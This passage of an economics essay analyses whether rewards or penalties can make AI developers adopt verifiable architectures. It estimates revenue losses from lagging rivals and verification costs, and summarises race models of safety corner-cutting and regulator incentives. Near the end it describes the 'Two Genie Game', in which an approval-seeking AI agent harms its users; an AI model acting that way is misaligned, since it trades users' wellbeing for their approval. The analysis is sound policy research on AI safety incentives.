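If a verifiable model reaches a given ability months after its opaque rivals, its developer loses sales in the meantime, and those lost sales may cost more than the extra computing. The size of the loss depends on how willing customers are to buy a model slightly worse than the best.

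Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about three months behind the best closed models on average. The open models are often much cheaper, yet Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) reports that sales of Anthropic's closed models grew about 14-fold in the year to the first half of 2026. Customers were evidently willing to pay for a small lead, or for the service that came with it.

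Customers could also leave quickly. Anthropic warned investors that customers might move to cheaper models or open-source alternatives, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and that many large clients had no long-term contract.

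OpenAI's autumn shows what a disappointing model can do. Sales surged after it released GPT-6 in September, then stalled, largely because of the lacklustre debut of GPT-6.2, according to the people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal for the article that Hindustan Times carried. Annualised revenue at the end of November was about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's own outlook, a shortfall of roughly $12 billion. So customers did not desert a weaker model at once, but they stopped spending more on it. (The outlook may simply have been too hopeful.)

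We can roughly estimate the cost of longer lags from Anthropic's past revenue by assuming that a developer running n months late earns what Anthropic earned n months before the third quarter of 2026.

| Lag | Quarterly revenue at that point | Shortfall against $17.0 billion | Shortfall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $11.6 billion | $5.4 billion | $21 billion |
| 6 months | $4.7 billion | $12.3 billion | $49 billion |
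| 9–12 months | $1.7 billion | $15.2 billion | $61 billion |

The last row uses the average for the second half of 2025. The true loss could be larger, because Anthropic's older models faced no better rivals when they were new, whereas the late developer's would. It could also be smaller, because more businesses now know how to use AI and might buy an older model if it came with guarantees. A developer with fewer customers also spends less serving them. If those savings equal half the lost revenue, a lag of 9–12 months costs about $30 billion a year in profit.

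### The condition for a safety-critical controller

An insulin pump's dose limiter or a grid's gatekeeper is a small program, so the best available guide to the cost of verifying it is the proof of the seL4 kernel. That proof took 20 person-years, and its team estimated that a similar kernel would take six. At an assumed $250,000 per person-year, the totals are $5 million and $1.5 million. Spread over five years of sales, $C$ is $1 million or $300,000 a year.

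A machine can check the proof, so the chances of passing might be 95% for the proved controller and 5% for an opaque one. The reward would then have to exceed $1.1 million a year at the original cost, or about $330,000 at the lower one. For a pump with 50,000 users, that is $7 to $22 per user a year. If an insurer charged $700,000 less for a pump with a proven maximum dose, that discount alone would cover the lower cost.

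A purchasing preference could also be enough. The Department of Health and Human Services had 134 AI contracts with a potential value of $138 million, an average of about $1 million. A developer that keeps a fifth of its sales as profit would need $5.6 million a year in extra contracts to cover the higher cost, and $1.7 million to cover the lower. One department could award the several contracts of this size that the developer would need.

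### The condition for a general-purpose model

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express, or $17.9 billion at a yearly rate. The article doesn't separate training from serving customers, so we assume half went to each.

A design with a compute penalty of 1.5, the low end for the Dual-Stream Transformer, would then add about $4.5 billion a year to training costs for a developer trying to keep up with opaque rivals. If inspectors judge interpretability less reliably than a machine checks a proof, and the chances of passing are again 90% and 30%, the reward has to exceed $7.5 billion a year. Federal agencies committed less than half that amount a year to all AI contracts, and only the profit on those contracts would count toward the reward.

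With the ParityTransformer's roughly tenfold penalty, keeping up would cost a developer an extra $80 billion a year. Accepting a lag of 9–12 months and losing about $30 billion in profit would be cheaper. Even so, the reward would have to be worth about $51 billion a year to one developer. A faster-growing government budget could bring the reward closer to that amount, but could not reach it soon.

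Only permission to sell is worth this much. Anthropic and OpenAI together had revenue of about $27 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of $108 billion, if the unconfirmed OpenAI figure is right. A rule that barred opaque models from a large market would let developers of verifiable models compete for much of this revenue. It would also lower $C$, because customers there could not choose a better opaque model while they waited.

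### The condition for an opaque model that supplies proofs

Suppose a software company uses an opaque frontier model to write programs with machine-checked proofs. At the vericoding benchmark's 27% success rate in Lean, the company would need an average of 3.7 attempts per program if the attempts are independent. If each attempt costs $20 and paying a person to review the specification costs $1,000, each proof costs an average of $1,074.

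If buyers pay $2,000 more for a proved program, and proved programs qualify 90 percentage points more often than others, the company gains an average of $1,800 per program and should supply the proofs. Repeated failures on the same problem could make proofs cost more than this, but better models should make them cheaper.

But a company with a verifiable architecture would earn the same $2,000 for the same proof. So $p_v - p_o$ is zero for the choice of architecture, and no reward is large enough to make up for a higher cost.

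### When developers race

So far, $C$ and $M$ have been fixed numbers, but what a developer loses by being careful depends on what its rivals do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyses this with a simple model in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at $1 - e$, and a disaster at 0, where $e$ stands for enmity. With $e = 1$, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

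Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one of $n$ equally careful teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and each such win is worth $se$ more than letting a rival win. But the team already wins one race in $n$, and it now risks an extra disaster in those. Nobody wants to change course when the two effects balance:

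$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

up to a maximum of 1. With $\mu = 1$ and full enmity, two teams choose $s = 0.5$ and a disaster follows half the time. Five teams choose $s = 0.2$, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, five teams still run a 60% risk, but two teams take every precaution.

More information about capabilities makes disaster more likely. If two fully hostile teams learn their own capabilities, or everyone's, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. When teams know everyone's capabilities, the leader cuts corners on safety whenever the runner-up is close behind. A certifier should therefore be careful about publishing how capable a model is, and it may be able to confirm that the model is safe without doing so.

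The race contains no rewards, but one is easy to add. Suppose every team receives a payment in proportion to its safety, worth $\rho$ at full safety, whether or not it wins. Cutting safety now also costs $\rho$, and the balance becomes

$$s = \frac{\mu}{e}\left(\frac{1}{n} + \rho\right).$$

Five fully hostile teams with $\mu = 1$ then need a reward worth 80% of the value of winning ($\rho = 0.8$) to choose complete safety. If certifiers make mistakes and the gap between the pass rates is only 0.6, the payment has to be a third larger than the value of winning. A reward that looks large compared with the cost of training may therefore have very little effect in a race for a dominant position.

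### Rewards compared with penalties

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares rewards for careful developers with penalties for careless ones. In its model, two companies race through about 100 rounds of development to win a large prize. A careful company pays a small cost each round and advances at speed 1. A careless company avoids that cost and advances at speed $s > 1$, but with probability $p_r$ it suffers a disaster and loses everything it gained. Companies copy whichever strategy earns more.

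Two careless companies reach the prize $s$ times as fast as two careful ones, but keep it only with probability $1 - p_r$. Both are better off careful if $(1 - p_r)s < 1$, or

$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{s}.$$

For one company deciding alone, carelessness is more tempting, because a careless company always beats a careful one. If the rival is equally likely to be either, being careful pays only when

$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{3s}.$$

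With $s = 1.5$, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. The range between them is a dilemma zone, where both companies would gain if both were careful, but neither is.

| Risk of disaster ($s = 1.5$) | Best for both companies | Without incentives | Effect of rewards | Effect of penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 78% | Careful | Careful | No change in behaviour | No change in behaviour |
| 33–78% | Careful | Careless | More care if they are cost-efficient | More care, even if they are fairly inefficient |
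| Below 33% | Careless | Careless | No change in behaviour | Strong ones hold back useful work |

The incentives come from rival companies. A penalising company slows down a careless rival, for instance by refusing to collaborate or reporting it to the authorities. A rewarding company speeds up a careful rival by sharing staff or knowledge. Both penalising and rewarding companies lose some of their own speed by doing this.

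A penalty can work even if it slows the company imposing it as much as it slows the rival. Slowing the rival from 1.5 to 0.75, with an equal loss of speed for the company, lowers the upper threshold from 78% to about 67%. Bringing the rival to a halt removes the dilemma zone. A reward works only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. A net gain of 1 lowers the threshold to 56%, and a net gain of 2 lowers it to 33%. Penalties did at least as well as rewards across most of the dilemma zone, except when a reward slowed the giver a lot but sped up the recipient much more.

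Companies that give rewards also remain rare, because a careful company does better by accepting rewards and giving none. Governments don't have this problem, since they pay for rewards from taxes. They can also reward a careful company whose rival is careless, which never happens in the race that Han and colleagues studied.

Suppose a government reward raises a company's speed by $\Delta$. Careful companies receive it with probability $p_v$ and careless ones with probability $p_o$. The careful company is faster on average if

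$$1 + p_v \Delta > s + p_o \Delta, \qquad \text{or} \qquad (p_v - p_o)\,\Delta > s - 1.$$

This is the earlier incentive condition with speed in place of money. For $s = 1.5$ and pass rates of 90% for careful companies and 30% for careless ones, the boost has to exceed 0.83. If careless companies pass 80% of the time, it has to exceed 5. If both pass equally often, or if companies would have been careful anyway, the reward only speeds up the race.

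Han and colleagues recommend rewards when nobody yet knows how risky a technology is, because a mistaken penalty would hold back useful work. They think penalties may be stronger where officials can tell early that the risk is high, as with new aircraft.

That advice leans too far towards rewards if a disaster harms the public. In the race, a disaster costs the careless company its own gains and nobody else anything. Suppose it also costs outsiders $h$ times the prize. Society as a whole then prefers care when

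$$p_r > \frac{s - 1}{s(1 + h)}.$$

If $s = 1.5$ and outsiders lose nine times the prize, the lower threshold falls from 33% to 3.3%. The dilemma then includes much of the zone where penalties seemed harmful.

### Paying regulators to stay vigilant

Both pass rates depend on the people who do the checking, who also respond to incentives. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) adds a market of private regulators to the same race. These resemble independent verification organizations, except that AI companies must hire one. A regulator can invest in good methods, which catch 60% of careless companies and cost it 1 unit, or do nothing and catch nobody. Companies see the regulator's choice before deciding how careful to be.

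If a government pays regulators a bounty for each careless company they catch, the policy fails because companies become careful when a regulator invests. The regulator then has nobody to catch and loses the 1 unit it invested. Regulators learn not to invest, and companies go back to being careless.

Bova and colleagues suggest paying every regulator and taking the money back if it missed something it should have caught. With a payment of 1.2, a regulator that invests keeps 0.2, because companies behave. One that doesn't invest has careless clients, misses them and ends up with nothing. In general the payment $g$ has to satisfy

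$$g > \frac{k}{1 - p_l^2},$$

where $k$ is the cost of investing and $p_l$ is the share of careless companies that a lazy regulator catches by luck.

This arrangement can still fail if companies stay careless whatever the regulator does. Even a good regulator then often loses its payment, so a payment of 1.2 no longer covers the investment. Under the same payoffs, the payment would have to be above 2.8. Payments that large would keep regulators investing even where the risks are low, which would lead to more overregulation.

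The government can take money back only if it finds out what the regulators missed, so the arrangement also needs back-checks like those in Gujarat.

### Newer models and what they leave out

Recent work adds the public to models of the race. *Trust or Check?* (2026) studies users who decide how often to monitor an AI system, and finds that weak enforcement lets unsafe development persist or even dominate. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025), bad publicity can replace a formal penalty, but not if the reporting is unreliable or safety costs too much.

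Small incentives may have no effect. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) simulated AI companies, users and governments from 64 different starting points. When both the reward and the fine were small, every run ended without cooperation. The paper studied misinformation, not architecture, but if a similar threshold applies to verifiable systems, governments could not rely on starting with a minimal preference for them and building on it.

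A threshold can also help a good design spread. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) examines when an AI agent that audits its own actions for harm can displace one that only seeks its users' approval. The cautious agent is less useful to each user, but users share their experiences and gradually notice the harm the other agent causes. The cautious agent almost always takes over once its adoption passes a critical level, but below that level the community drifts back to the approval-seeking agent.

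If verifiable AI behaved like this, a temporary reward could be enough, because the government could stop paying once adoption had passed the critical level. But the takeover is permanent, even if the agent's idea of harm differs from the community's. A government that rewarded systems with the wrong specification could make that specification permanent.

None of these papers estimated its parameters from AI companies' accounts or accident records, so the thresholds show how the incentives work rather than how much any government should pay. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists several basic questions for future research, including how public scandals change developers' incentives and which institutions best align competition with safety.

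The race models of Armstrong, Han and their colleagues also end with a winner and a prize. Competition in commercial AI has been less final. OpenAI spent much of 2026 catching up with Anthropic, a younger company, and both earned billions of dollars during that time. If second place pays this well, developers have less reason to cut corners than in the models, and a moderate reward might achieve more.

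In Han and colleagues' race, safety is a choice between two speeds, and a company can become careful at any time and still reach the same prize a little later. This leaves out the difficulty and risk of changing designs, which matter more for verifiable architectures. A developer that switches to an interpretable design may have to retrain its model from scratch and replace much of its software, and may find after two years that the design doesn't scale.
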